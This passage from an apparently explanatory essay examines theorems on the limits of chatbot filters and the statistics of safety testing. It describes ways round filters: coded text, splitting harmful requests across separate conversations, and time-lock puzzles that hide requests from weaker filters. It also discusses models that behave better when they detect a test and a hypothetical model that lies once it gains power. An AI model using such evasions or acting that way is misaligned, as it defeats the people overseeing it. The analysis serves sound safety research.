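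Millière argues that jailbreaks work through in-context learning. A model that adapts to whatever the user writes will adapt to hostile text too, so developers may be unable to remove the weakness without severely damaging the model's abilities. In the mixture picture, in-context learning is the shift in the odds that a prompt produces. A program that always refuses is immune because it learns nothing from its prompts.

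This is a better explanation than developer carelessness for why jailbreaks have survived several years of safety training. But it doesn't establish that a model that learns its task from the user must also learn its limits from the user. A new clerk can take instructions about filing from an employer without becoming open to instructions to commit fraud. Perhaps a model could likewise keep the two separate, and only experiments can settle how far training can achieve this. Millière concludes that the problem may be intrinsically difficult, which is weaker than saying it is impossible.

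### Filters that judge meaning

If a model can't reliably restrain itself, a developer can put a filter in front of it or behind it. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, studied what such filters can achieve. They describe a filter as a function f and write P for the set of permitted texts (not a probability here):

f(x) = x if x is in P, and otherwise f(x) = x′

The replacement x′ is permitted text, such as "I am unable to answer". A syntactic filter checks a text for patterns, such as a forbidden word, while a semantic filter classifies it by what it means or does. Glukhov and colleagues give two main arguments that semantic filters can't be perfect.

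Chatbots write computer programs, and a developer may want to block the harmful ones. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no procedure can answer a yes-or-no question about what a program does correctly for every program, unless the answer is the same for all of them. To see why, suppose a filter could always tell whether a program will delete the user's files. Someone could take any harmless calculation and add an instruction to delete the files once it finishes. The combined program would delete the files only if the calculation finished, so the filter could also tell whether any calculation finishes. Alan Turing had already proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program. Mathematicians call such a question undecidable.

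Turing's and Rice's theorems concern idealised machines with unlimited memory. Glukhov and colleagues admit that Rice's result "does not technically apply" to real computers, which have limited memory and limited inputs. A program running in limited memory must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state, after which it will repeat itself forever. It is therefore always possible in principle to find out which by watching the program for long enough, but this can take impractically long, since even 300 bits of memory have about 10⁹⁰ possible states.

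The same is true of prompts. Their number is finite, so a table that marked each one as harmful or harmless would be a perfect filter, provided people agreed on the marks. No one could write that table, but because it exists mathematically, undecidability can't be what makes perfect filtering impossible for a real chatbot. The remaining obstacle is the practical difficulty of judging programs. Glukhov and colleagues point to the long struggle to detect deliberately hidden viruses, which is good evidence of that difficulty but doesn't prove mathematically that perfect filtering is impossible.

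Rice's theorem also applies only to filters that must classify every program correctly, including harmless ones. A filter that blocks all computer code never lets a virus through. A less drastic filter could allow only programs it can prove harmless, as Dalrymple and colleagues propose. Both filters will over-refuse, meaning they will block some harmless programs.

The other argument, which concerns coded text, works even when every text has a limited length. Glukhov and colleagues start from a reasonable principle: if a text is harmful, a coded version of it is harmful too, as long as the recipient can decode it. They assume that the model can apply any code the user describes, and that the filter doesn't know which code the user has in mind. Let Σₙ be the set of all texts of at most n tokens. Then there are only two possibilities for the permitted texts:

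P = ∅ or P = Σₙ

The filter must permit everything or nothing. If it permitted some texts and forbade others, some code would turn a forbidden text into a permitted one, and the user might know that code. By the principle, the permitted text would then be harmful and the filter should have forbidden it, which contradicts the starting assumption.

The theorem allows for a system that withholds every answer, since permitting nothing is one of the two outcomes. Taken literally, this rules out even a refusal message, but elsewhere in the paper Glukhov and colleagues accept a single fixed reply, which carries no information. A choice between two replies could in principle serve as a signal.

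The proof is weaker than it looks because it allows any code at all. In one such code, "Have a nice day" could stand for a complete recipe for a bomb. The code book would have to contain the recipe, so anyone able to decode the message would already have it. Glukhov and colleagues recognise part of this problem, noting that attackers usually don't know which texts a filter will permit and would have to rely on codes that work on any text. Ordinary codes of that sort tend to produce gibberish, which a filter can block without understanding it.

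The theorem also covers only filters that read the response alone. A filter that also reads the prompt may find the user's instructions for the code there. Glukhov and colleagues say their strict result doesn't extend to such filters, although they expect other difficulties to remain.

One of those difficulties seems more serious in practice than either theorem. A person can split a harmful request into harmless parts and ask for each part in a separate conversation or from a different company's chatbot. A filter that checks one conversation at a time would find nothing to block. The user must know how the parts fit together, which rules out many people but not everyone. Glukhov and colleagues recommend borrowing methods from computer security, such as restricting which tools and data a model can reach when it handles text from untrusted people.

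### Filters weaker than the model

Blocking gibberish stops harmful prompts only if they look strange. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some models, harmful prompts can look ordinary. Co-author Shafi Goldwasser shared the 2012 Turing Award for her work on cryptography. A peer-reviewed version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), appeared at a conference.

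Their theorem relies on a difference in computing power. Filters are usually smaller than the models they protect, because a large filter would add cost and delay. Llama Guard 4, one of Meta's filters, has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest chatbots. The set-up has four parts:

- G is a source of innocent prompts, varied enough that there are a great many of them.
- G′ is an attacker's source of harmful prompts, and it runs about as fast as G.
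- M′ is a language model.
- The filter reads each prompt and decides whether to pass it to M′. It can't see the model's parameters while it does this.

The theorem states that for any such G, there are a G′ and a model M′ such that prompts from G′ make M′ produce harmful answers, and any filter that runs much faster than M′ can do only very slightly better than guessing at telling those prompts from the prompts of G.

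The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which Ronald Rivest and two colleagues introduced in 1996 as a way to send a message into the future. Such a puzzle is quick to make but slow to solve, however many computers share the work. The solver squares a number r, squares the result, and so on t times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n, which is the product of two primes, p and q. Someone who knows p and q can get the answer in far fewer steps.

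For example, let r = 2, t = 10 and n = 7 × 11 = 77. The solver squares ten times and obtains 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. The puzzle's maker can replace the exponent 2¹⁰ = 1,024 with its remainder after division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. That remainder is 4, and 2⁴ is 16. With primes hundreds of digits long and a very large t, the maker still needs only a moment, but the solver may need hours.

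In the proof, the attacker hides a harmful request in a puzzle that takes time to solve, and disguises the puzzle as an ordinary prompt. The model has enough time to solve it, but the filter doesn't, and it can't distinguish the prompt from an ordinary one.

Ball and colleagues' theorem explicitly requires the filter to accept innocent prompts with high probability, so a filter that rejects everything is not a counterexample. Developers care about filters that meet this condition because they leave the chatbot usable. The result doesn't depend on undecidability or prompts of unlimited length, so a finite context window is no defence if the disguised puzzle fits within it.

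The security of time-lock puzzles is an assumption. Cryptographers believe that repeated squaring has no shortcut for people who don't know the primes, but nobody has proved it, and a large quantum computer would break the original puzzle. Newer puzzles rest on a problem that may withstand quantum computers, but Ball and colleagues left open whether their proof could be adapted to all of these puzzles.

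The formal theorem covers only filters that are much faster than the model. If the model takes about t steps for each token, the filter must take fewer than roughly t^ε steps, for some unspecified ε between 0 and 1. For example, if ε were one half and the model took a trillion steps, the theorem would cover filters that take fewer than about a million steps. A filter one-hundredth the size of the model would take ten billion steps, so the theorem would not cover it.

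A more basic limit is that M′ is a model Ball and colleagues construct for the proof, not a commercial chatbot like ChatGPT or Claude. It checks each prompt for a locked request and, if it finds one, takes the time to unlock it and then obeys. On nearly all innocent prompts it behaves exactly like the model they built it from, so ordinary testing would be very unlikely to reveal the difference. They grant that its behaviour may be "contrived". They have proved that some models defeat every fast filter, but this doesn't imply that any particular model on the market does.

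They have two answers. First, an outside company or regulator that supplies a filter without seeing inside the model can't rule out that the model is like M′, so the filter would have to work for every model. Second, cryptographers have learned to take contrived weaknesses seriously. In 2016, for example, someone used a flaw that had looked like a theoretical curiosity to steal more than $60 million through Ethereum, a network for digital contracts. The theft supports caution, but it can't show that the same thing will happen with chatbots.

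Their first answer applies much less strongly to the developers themselves. OpenAI can inspect its own models' parameters and knows how it trained them, unlike the outsider in the theorem. Ball and colleagues draw a similar lesson for governments, arguing that auditors should have access to a model's internals. They also conclude that developers must spend at least as much on safety as on capability. That goes beyond the proof, which shows that filters much weaker than the model can fail, but not that equally strong ones would succeed.

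Ball and colleagues also prove a theorem about filters that read both the prompt and the response. It covers even filters with more computing power than the model, as long as they can't break the cryptography. But for this theorem they construct the definition of harm along with the model, so that an answer counts as harmful if a hidden puzzle inside it has a harmful solution. They point out that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out catching plain-English instructions for a bomb. It is more relevant to something like a long business plan whose bad effects would appear only after a company followed it.

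### An argument from Gödel

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes the broadest claim, arguing that for any finite set of guardrails, there is a prompt that defeats it. The peer-reviewed journal IEEE Security & Privacy published the proof, and NIST announced that there will "always be a way" to make an AI system ignore its rules.

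The argument builds on the logician Kurt Gödel, who proved in 1931 that any consistent set of rules for proving statements of arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. (The rules may be as many as one likes, provided that a computer could list them.) Vassilev uses a version that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. Let Π be the developer's policy, and let Γ be the set of prompts that the policy deems unacceptable and blocks. A checker C receives a statement T and a proposed proof p, and returns 1 only if T is true and p proves it. Vassilev's theorem is that for every checker there is a true statement T for which

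C(T, p) ≠ 1 for every p

So the checker will never accept a proof of T. The statement in question is "every program that outputs x is longer than n", where x is a prompt in Γ and n is a large number. Only finitely many programs have length n or less, but Γ is infinite, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by adding harmless words. The statement must therefore be true of some prompts in Γ.

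A program could search through all the prompts in Γ and all possible proofs until it finds a proof of the statement for some prompt x, and then output x. This program can be short, because it needs only a fixed set of instructions plus the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write, or 20 bits if n is a million. If it ever found a proof, a short program would output a prompt that no short program can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can't prove the statement for any prompt. The argument resembles the old puzzle about "the smallest number that nobody can describe in under twenty words", a phrase that itself describes the number in under twenty words.

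Vassilev's conclusion that some harmful prompts will get past any policy doesn't follow from this. The statement that the checker can't prove is about the length of the programs that output x, not whether x is harmful. A filter can block a prompt without any information about such programs. Moreover, the proof takes x from Γ, which Vassilev defines as the set of prompts that the policy blocks, so the guardrails have already stopped x.

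The program that always refuses has a finite and very simple policy, and it blocks every prompt, so Γ contains everything. Vassilev's theorem applies to this program, so there are prompts for which no checker can prove how long the shortest program is, but none of them gets a harmful answer. Unlike the theorems of Wolf, Glukhov and Ball and their colleagues, Vassilev's has no assumption that excludes this program, so it can't establish the conclusion Vassilev draws from it.

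Vassilev gives another version for real systems, whose finite context windows make Γ finite. The proof has two cases. In one, short programs can output every forbidden prompt, so the statement about x is false. Vassilev counts this as satisfying the theorem because the checker doesn't prove the statement. But a working checker shouldn't prove a false statement, and the theorem was supposed to provide a true one. The other case repeats the argument about the searching program and again fails to connect program length to harm.

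Someone might repair the argument by replacing the statement about program length with one about harm, and by requiring the filter to allow every harmless prompt. The argument would then resemble Glukhov and colleagues' use of Rice's theorem and face the same difficulty, that real computers are finite. Vassilev's broader claim may still be true of every useful chatbot. The record of jailbreaks supports it as an observation about existing systems, but neither that record nor a journal's peer review fixes the gap in the proof.

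### A theorem in the other direction

Ji and colleagues' theorem about InferenceGuard seems to contradict the pessimistic results. They proved that an ideal version of the method would almost surely keep a model's responses safe, whereas Wolf and colleagues proved that a fairly short prompt can bring bad behaviour back.

Both theorems can be true because they use different measures of safety. Wolf and colleagues assume that every sentence has a correct score, whether or not a program can work it out. In Ji and colleagues' theorem, "safe" means only that the total cost assigned by the cost model stays within its budget. If the cost model always recognised harm, the ideal version of their method would make harmful responses impossible. The weight α in Wolf's theorem would then be exactly zero, so the theorem wouldn't apply.

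However, real cost models make mistakes. A harmful response that the cost model scores as harmless keeps its original probability, and a prompt may be able to make it more likely. Coded text raises a similar problem, because a cost model that can't decode a response has no basis for giving it a high score.

The working version of InferenceGuard also chooses from a limited number of candidate continuations. Wolf and colleagues calculated that in the simpler case, where a developer generates n complete responses and chooses the best, an attacker needs at most (log n)/β extra sentences. This limit doesn't directly apply to InferenceGuard, which chooses repeatedly while the response is still unfinished, but it suggests that having more candidates doesn't make up for failing to recognise harm correctly.

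### Whether anyone can find the prompt

Even a correct proof that a bad prompt exists may have little practical importance, because security depends on how hard the prompt is to find. Every encrypted connection to a bank has a similar weakness, since anyone who guesses the secret key can read the messages. A typical key has 128 bits. At a billion guesses a second, trying every key would take about 10²² years, so banks don't worry that the right guess exists.

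The theorems differ in whether they show how to find a jailbreak. Wolf and colleagues' proof describes how to construct the prompt. The construction needs text from the model's bad source, which an attacker can't access directly, but the stand-in they used worked well enough on Llama 2. A close stand-in is harder to produce for commercial chatbots, because their developers don't let outsiders download the parameters. Other ways of finding a jailbreak may not be hard.

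Ball and colleagues' theorem includes the claim that the attacker's prompts are easy to construct, since their source runs about as fast as the source of innocent prompts. But the prompts work only if a model will open the puzzles and obey the instructions inside. Glukhov and colleagues write that attackers may not be able to find or exploit the unverifiable cases reliably, so requiring a filter to verify everything may be "overly conservative". They worry more about codes and about harmless parts that combine into a harmful whole, because attackers can deliberately look for ways to use those.

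Vassilev emphasises that his proof gives attackers no method for breaking guardrails. According to Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*, he wants red teams to search constantly for new harmful prompts and developers to update the guardrails against each one found. He also wants companies to be ready to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The goal is to reach a point where "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". He says even partial security requires this expense.

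This advice is sensible whether or not his theorem is right. It even fits a little awkwardly with the theorem, which would be equally true of a chatbot that took an afternoon to jailbreak and one that took a century. The two differ only in how long a jailbreak takes, which developers can change.

Vassilev compares new jailbreaks with unknown flaws in ordinary software, which have often taken the resources of a nation-state to find and use. Chatbots were not yet that hard to jailbreak in 2026. GAO staff needed less than 12 hours for each one they tested. Once someone publishes a jailbreak, others can use it without repeating the search until the developer blocks it, so how quickly developers update their chatbots may matter as much as how hard jailbreaks are to find.

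A bank can estimate how much work it would take to guess an encryption key because it knows how many keys there are and because cryptographers have searched for decades without finding a shortcut. Chatbot developers can't make a comparable calculation because nobody knows how many successful jailbreaks a given model has or how close together they are. They can only estimate how hard it is to find one by paying people to look.

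## What can a finite number of tests show?

A finite number of tests can show that a chatbot's failure rate is probably below some limit. More tests lower the limit, though never to zero. The limit applies only to prompts like the ones the testers tried.

### The rule of three

Suppose a developer sends a chatbot 10,000 prompts and finds nothing wrong with any of the responses. If the true failure rate is p, each response has a probability of 1 − p of being acceptable. If the tests are also independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances of another, all n responses are acceptable with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean run becomes. Statisticians usually look for the rate at which its probability has dropped to 5%:

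(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

The statistical rule of three gives 3/n as a 95% upper bound on the failure rate when n tests produce no failures. For 10,000 tests, the bound is 3 in 10,000. If the true rate were any higher, fewer than one developer in twenty would get through 10,000 tests without a failure.

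The bound is not an estimate. A flawless chatbot would pass all 10,000 tests, but one that fails once in 50,000 responses would also pass them all about 82% of the time, and the developer couldn't tell which of the two it had. A single failure among the tests raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two failures raise it to 6.3/n. (Comparing two products takes a further calculation, because both rates are uncertain.)

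Whether 3 in 10,000 is a low rate depends on how many people use the chatbot. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) write in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. OpenAI counted more than 2.5 billion messages a day to ChatGPT alone in July 2025. The table uses a round figure of one billion a day.

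| Clean tests | Highest failure rate they leave open | Failures a day at a billion messages |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

At ChatGPT's volume in mid-2025, 10,000 tests without a failure could not rule out as many as 750,000 failures a day. These figures hold only if the tests are a random sample of everything people send. If all 10,000 prompts had been requests for help with weapons, the bound would apply only to such requests, a small part of the traffic.

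### What aircraft engineers concluded

Aircraft software engineers faced this problem decades ago. Aviation regulators expect a flight-control system to fail catastrophically less than about once in a billion flying hours. By the rule of three, showing this through testing would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one computer. With a thousand computers running side by side, it would still take about 340 years.

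In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA published this argument as *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also considered a common-sense remedy: having several teams write the same program separately and going with the majority's output. If two versions each fail once in 10,000 runs and their failures are independent, both fail on the same run once in 100 million. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program in the 1980s, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli pointed out that showing the failures to be independent would also take an infeasible amount of testing.

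The same difficulty affects defence in depth for chatbots. If refusal training fails on one harmful prompt in a thousand and a classifier misses one in a thousand, both will fail on one in a million only when the failures are independent. A disguise that gets a harmful prompt past the model may well get it past the classifier too, and the combined failure rate could then be close to one in a thousand.

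Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), asked what a clean record implies about the future. Suppose someone starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and then watches it run for t hours without a failure. The probability that it will run for another s hours without one is:

t / (t + s)

A program that has run for a year without a failure has an even chance of running for another year without one. Nearly the same formula applies to prompts. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the chance that the next 10,000 responses will also have none is about one half, and the chance that the next billion will have none is about one in 100,000.

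Aircraft engineers have evidence besides testing, such as mathematical proofs about parts of the program, records of how carefully a team wrote and checked it, and the history of similar systems in service. Littlewood and Strigini considered such evidence valuable, but they didn't think it could justify claiming a failure rate as low as one in a billion. A better approach is to design the system to rely less on the software. A nuclear reactor with a simple hard-wired shutdown system beside its computer can tolerate a computer that fails once in several thousand emergencies, and testing can establish a rate like that.

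Chatbot developers can test faster than aircraft engineers because each test takes seconds and they can run many copies of a model at once. If each test cost a tenth of a cent to run and grade, three billion tests would cost $3 million, which a large AI company could afford. For chatbots, the number of tests may be less of an obstacle than the assumptions behind the formula.

### Tests that don't resemble use

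The rule of three requires independent tests. Developers often produce large test sets by having a model reword a few prompts. If 10,000 prompts consist of 100 requests in 100 wordings each, and a chatbot tends to treat all wordings of a request alike, the developer learns little more than it would from 100 tests. The bound is then closer to 3 in 100 than to 3 in 10,000.

The tests must also resemble what people actually send. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations*, published on 13 November 2026, makes recommendations on this problem based on the company's own testing experience. According to the document, when Anthropic calls a model safer than its predecessor, the company means that the model scored better on a set of tests that somebody built. The company admits that good tests are hard to build.

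One criticism of single-prompt tests is that people who want harmful information often escalate gradually, so a model that handles the first message well may fail by the fifth. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes Anthropic's example of a user who presents a romance scam as an effort to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question looks harmless, and the purpose becomes clear only from the whole conversation.

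In Anthropic's recommended design, one model plays the user and responds to each reply from the tested model, so the conversation can develop differently each time. A grader then reads the whole conversation and marks it as a failure if any of the tested model's responses is inappropriate. If a chatbot gave an inappropriate reply in 1% of turns, and the turns were independent, it would fail 1% of single-prompt tests but about 18% of twenty-turn conversations. A failure rate therefore means little unless the developer says whether it counts responses or conversations.

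Anthropic also criticises the refusal rate, the share of prompts that a model declines to answer. A model that refused every question about suicide would get a perfect score while leaving people in crisis without help. Anthropic calls that refusal "itself, a failure" (quoted in Ryan, *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*). The company recommends measuring over-refusal alongside harmful answers, and asking psychologists, biologists and other experts what a good response would be. Scores can also change when testers switch from multiple-choice to open questions or reorder the options. If a model saw the test questions during training, a good score may show only that it recognises them.

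These criticisms are sensible, and Anthropic had some reason not to make them, because its own scores depend on such tests. But a developer that simulates users is still guessing how real ones will behave. In separate guidance on testing for users' wellbeing, Anthropic asks for variations in tone and circumstances that might occur in real use. A developer can't know before release whether it has included the right ones.

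A chatbot may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, a problem that flight computers don't have. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal state to look for signs that it was treating a situation as a test. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, those signs were connected to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic's system card gives little or no indication of how the model's behaviour changed. If the model behaves better when it detects a test, the measured failure rate is too low, and more tests of the same kind won't correct it.

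### Graders, updates and attackers

Testing also requires deciding whether each response was a failure. When there are thousands of responses, another language model, known as a judge, usually does this. Kumari's account of Anthropic's recommendations lists several mistakes judges make, such as favouring long answers or marking a response that contains harmful information as safe because it also includes a warning.

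*Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a study of safety training, shows how much a judge's accuracy can depend on the material. Its judge, a model with 70 billion parameters, decided whether a response refused a request or complied with it. It was right on 118 of 120 clear examples (98.33%). The researchers then compared it with human graders on responses to harmless requests that a model might wrongly refuse. Many of these responses looked like compliance but didn't really help. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge scored 0.48, the widely used classifier WildGuard scored 0.60, and a judge written specially for this task scored 0.81.

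A judge that made only two mistakes in 120 could still have a true error rate as high as 5%, which is too high to measure rare failures reliably. Even a judge that wrongly flagged just one safe response in a thousand would produce three million false alarms in three billion tests. Staff could check those by hand, at considerable expense, but they would miss any harmful responses the judge had passed.

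The bound also applies only to the version that the developer tested. Companies retrain their models, rewrite the hidden instructions and adjust the classifiers, and after each change the earlier test results are only indirect evidence about the new system. Changing a setting can also make a large difference, even when the model stays the same. The network-equipment company Cisco found that attacks over several turns succeeded against Grok 4.1 Fast 88.30% of the time, but 43.47% with its reasoning mode switched on. Developers can repeat automated tests fairly easily after every change, but thousands of hours of work by human attackers are much harder to repeat.

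The weakest assumption is that prompts arrive at random. Suppose one plausible prompt in a trillion gets past a chatbot's safeguards. Three billion random tests would have about a 0.3% chance of including such a prompt. But attackers don't search at random, and once one of them finds such a prompt, people can send it any number of times.

Red-teaming fits this situation better, and a version of the rule of three applies to it, counting hours instead of prompts. If testers work for 3,000 hours and find no universal jailbreak, the 95% upper bound on the discovery rate is one per 1,000 hours. A thousand equally skilled outsiders spending an hour each could therefore still find one. The calculation assumes that outsiders are no better than the testers and have no new methods, which becomes less likely as time passes.

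### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

Ordinary tests discard information because they record only whether a response passed. A prompt that gets a refusal may still have a small chance of getting a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. For a specific harmful sentence, researchers can calculate it by multiplying the model's probabilities for each token, even if the model would write the sentence only once in a billion attempts.

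The forecast then uses extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a thousand years from a much shorter record. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

For many kinds of data, the highest scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores from their tests and extend it to larger numbers of prompts. On this line, each tenfold increase in prompts divides −log p by the same factor, where p is the elicitation probability of the riskiest prompt. Suppose p is 10⁻⁸ for 100 prompts and 10⁻⁴ for 1,000. The exponent has halved, so the method forecasts 10⁻² for 10,000 prompts and 10⁻¹ for 100,000. A developer would then have reason to expect a harmful answer even if none had appeared in testing.

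To test this, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk in 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were that close. The average error was about a factor of 50, which suggests that a minority of forecasts missed by much more. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of about a factor of 250. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a developer overconfident, and the simpler method underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

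Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact sentence, although a model could word the same instructions in many other ways. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers repeatedly sampled whole answers and checked them for a telltale word. The average error was only about a factor of 1.5. They also found that the total risk can be high even if no single prompt is dangerous. If a million prompts each have a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is about 63%.

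The method makes better use of a test set than counting failures does, but its forecasts still cover only prompts from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt to the model or users who start asking for new things. Their largest forecasts covered up to a thousand times as many queries as the tests. Forecasting from 1,000 tests to a billion messages would mean extending the line to a million times as many queries, and they could not check whether it stays straight that far.

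Wu and Hilton (2024) had studied a narrower problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They compared two ways to estimate how often a small model will produce a particular token when given random text of a known kind, without having to observe the model producing it.

One way is importance sampling, in which researchers deliberately search for inputs that produce the token and then correct for the search. Suppose the search makes certain inputs 1,000 times as common as they would naturally be, and one sample in 100 produces the token. Counting each such sample as a thousandth gives an estimate of one in 100,000. The other way is to record the numbers inside the model on ordinary inputs, fit a smooth distribution to them, and calculate how often they would take values that produce the token. This can give an estimate even if nobody finds an input that produces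 it.

Wu and Hilton tested several versions of two approaches, importance sampling and extrapolation from the model's internal numbers, on eight kinds of text, including English, Spanish and computer code. On an error score where lower is better, one importance sampling method averaged 2.2 in one small model and 3.2 in another. The better of the two extrapolation methods scored 3.8 and 4.9, and always giving the same answer scored 6.5 and 6.9. Both approaches therefore worked to some degree, but the models were tiny and a single token is much simpler than a harmful plan.

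A follow-up, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), identifies a weakness in each approach. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often finds no input that produces them, so it gives an estimate of zero, which may be falsely reassuring. Extrapolation tends to give estimates that are too high, because extreme values inside language models are more common than the fitted distribution implies. The follow-up proposes splitting a rare event into steps that are each fairly common. An event with a probability of one in a million could consist of six steps, each with a one in ten chance of happening once the previous step has happened. Researchers can estimate each step's probability from a modest number of samples and multiply the results. To use this method on a chatbot, someone would still have to choose a score that rises steadily as a response gets closer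 to real harm.

After release, a developer can see what people actually ask. Jones and colleagues suggest using their forecasts on live traffic, and Anthropic has since introduced a system in which a model assesses each conversation after it responds. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5's assessments flag 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labels potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones, while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. The paper also says the system has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed. This is useful evidence about real attackers, but it arrives after the model has answered them. The 78% also measures agreement with another classifier, so it leaves out any harm that both miss.

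### Whether tests can verify anything about the future

The philosopher Marcus Arvan thinks that no amount of testing will do. In Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, he argues that a language model can face a practically infinite number of situations and that researchers will only ever observe a tiny subset of them. Many different rules of behaviour would produce the same results in that subset. One such rule is to tell humans the truth. Another is to tell them the truth until gaining power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and to lie from then on. Until that moment, both rules fit all the same data. Arvan concludes that nobody can know whether a model is aligned, meaning that its behaviour reliably follows human values, until it misbehaves. (The date has passed, but any later one would serve him as well.)

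The obvious reply to Arvan is that all reasoning from experience has this form. In the 1950s the philosopher Nelson Goodman defined "grue" so that it applies to things that people examine before a certain date and find green, and to other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined before that date and found green is also grue, so the evidence fits both descriptions equally well, yet nobody expects emeralds first examined after that date to be blue. Similarly, the record of a bridge that has stood for fifty years, or of a friend who has always been honest, is consistent with a change tomorrow. If Arvan's argument showed that tests of chatbots are worthless, it would also show that nobody can learn anything from experience. It would undermine his own remedy too, which is to control AI as societies control people, through police, military and social practices that deter misbehaviour, because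 the only reason to think deterrence will work tomorrow is that it has worked before.

The reply refutes the claim that tests prove nothing because other rules fit the data, but it doesn't show that tests of chatbots are as good as tests of bridges. People trust a bridge partly because they understand what holds it up, and they understand far less about what produces a chatbot's answers. Unlike an emerald, Mythos 5.2 can apparently detect that someone is examining it, at least some of the time. Arvan is also right that no model has ever had control over humanity, so testers can't sample such situations. The rule of three gives a bound only for the population that testers sampled, which can't include future situations.

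But Arvan's example is weaker than his general point. A language model normally gets today's date from its prompt, so a tester can write in a later date and see what happens. Faking power over humanity convincingly would be much harder. Two models that follow different rules must also differ somewhere in their parameters, even if they have behaved identically so far. Arvan says that studying a model's internals can't reveal which rule it follows either, but his example shows only that past behaviour can't. Today's tools for reading parameters may be too poor to find the difference, but that is a practical limitation that better tools could remove.

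Petr Spelda and Vit Stritecky, two security researchers at Charles University in Prague, state the pessimistic case mathematically in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety* (2025). They treat a response as a series of guesses. At each token, the model must guess whether the token belongs to the safest response it could give, and each wrong guess counts as a mistake. They ask how many mistakes the model could make in the worst case.

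The answer depends on a quantity called Littlestone's dimension. It is defined using a tree of yes-or-no questions about which of several candidate responses is right, where an opponent may give either answer as long as some candidate still fits. The dimension is the depth of the largest complete tree of this kind, and an opponent can force any fixed guessing strategy to make that many mistakes. With eight candidates, it can't be more than three, because each further level doubles the number of candidates the tree needs. Computer scientists have shown, under a widely used assumption about hard problems, that no fast procedure can calculate the dimension for every set of candidates, or even estimate it to within a constant factor. Spelda and Stritecky conclude that developers can't efficiently predict how many mistakes a model will make.

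This result concerns only the worst case over all possible sets of responses, and the set belonging to a particular chatbot might be easier. It also concerns only calculating a guaranteed limit in advance. A developer can still run the model, count its mistakes and apply the rule of three without calculating Littlestone's dimension.

Spelda and Stritecky see a benefit in this difficulty, which they call safety symmetry. If developers can't calculate where a model will fail, attackers can't either, so they may be unable to break its safeguards predictably. But attackers can keep trying until something works, without predicting where the model will fail, as GAO's staff did with four chatbots in 2026.

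The paper's suggestion about induction is more promising. It draws on the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, who accepts that nobody can prove that the future will resemble the past. But one can prove that certain methods of learning from errors will, in the long run, predict almost as well as the best available method, whatever the future brings. The average gap between the two shrinks towards zero as the number of predictions grows. Spelda and Stritecky argue that if a model's behaviour is unpredictable, learning from it in this way is the only sound course. A developer who studies each failure and updates the safeguards does something similar. However, Schurz's guarantee covers only average error over a long series, so it gives little assurance where a single failure, such as usable instructions for a biological weapon, could be catastrophic.

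## How do developers describe the risk that remains?

OpenAI and Anthropic both admit in their own documents that their safeguards leave some risk. They give several reasons, but only OpenAI comes close to citing the number of things people can type. They describe the size of the risk using failure rates, verbal ratings, capability thresholds, amounts of red-teaming and structured arguments. Each is informative, but none shows how often a chatbot harms people in ordinary use.

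### The reasons they give

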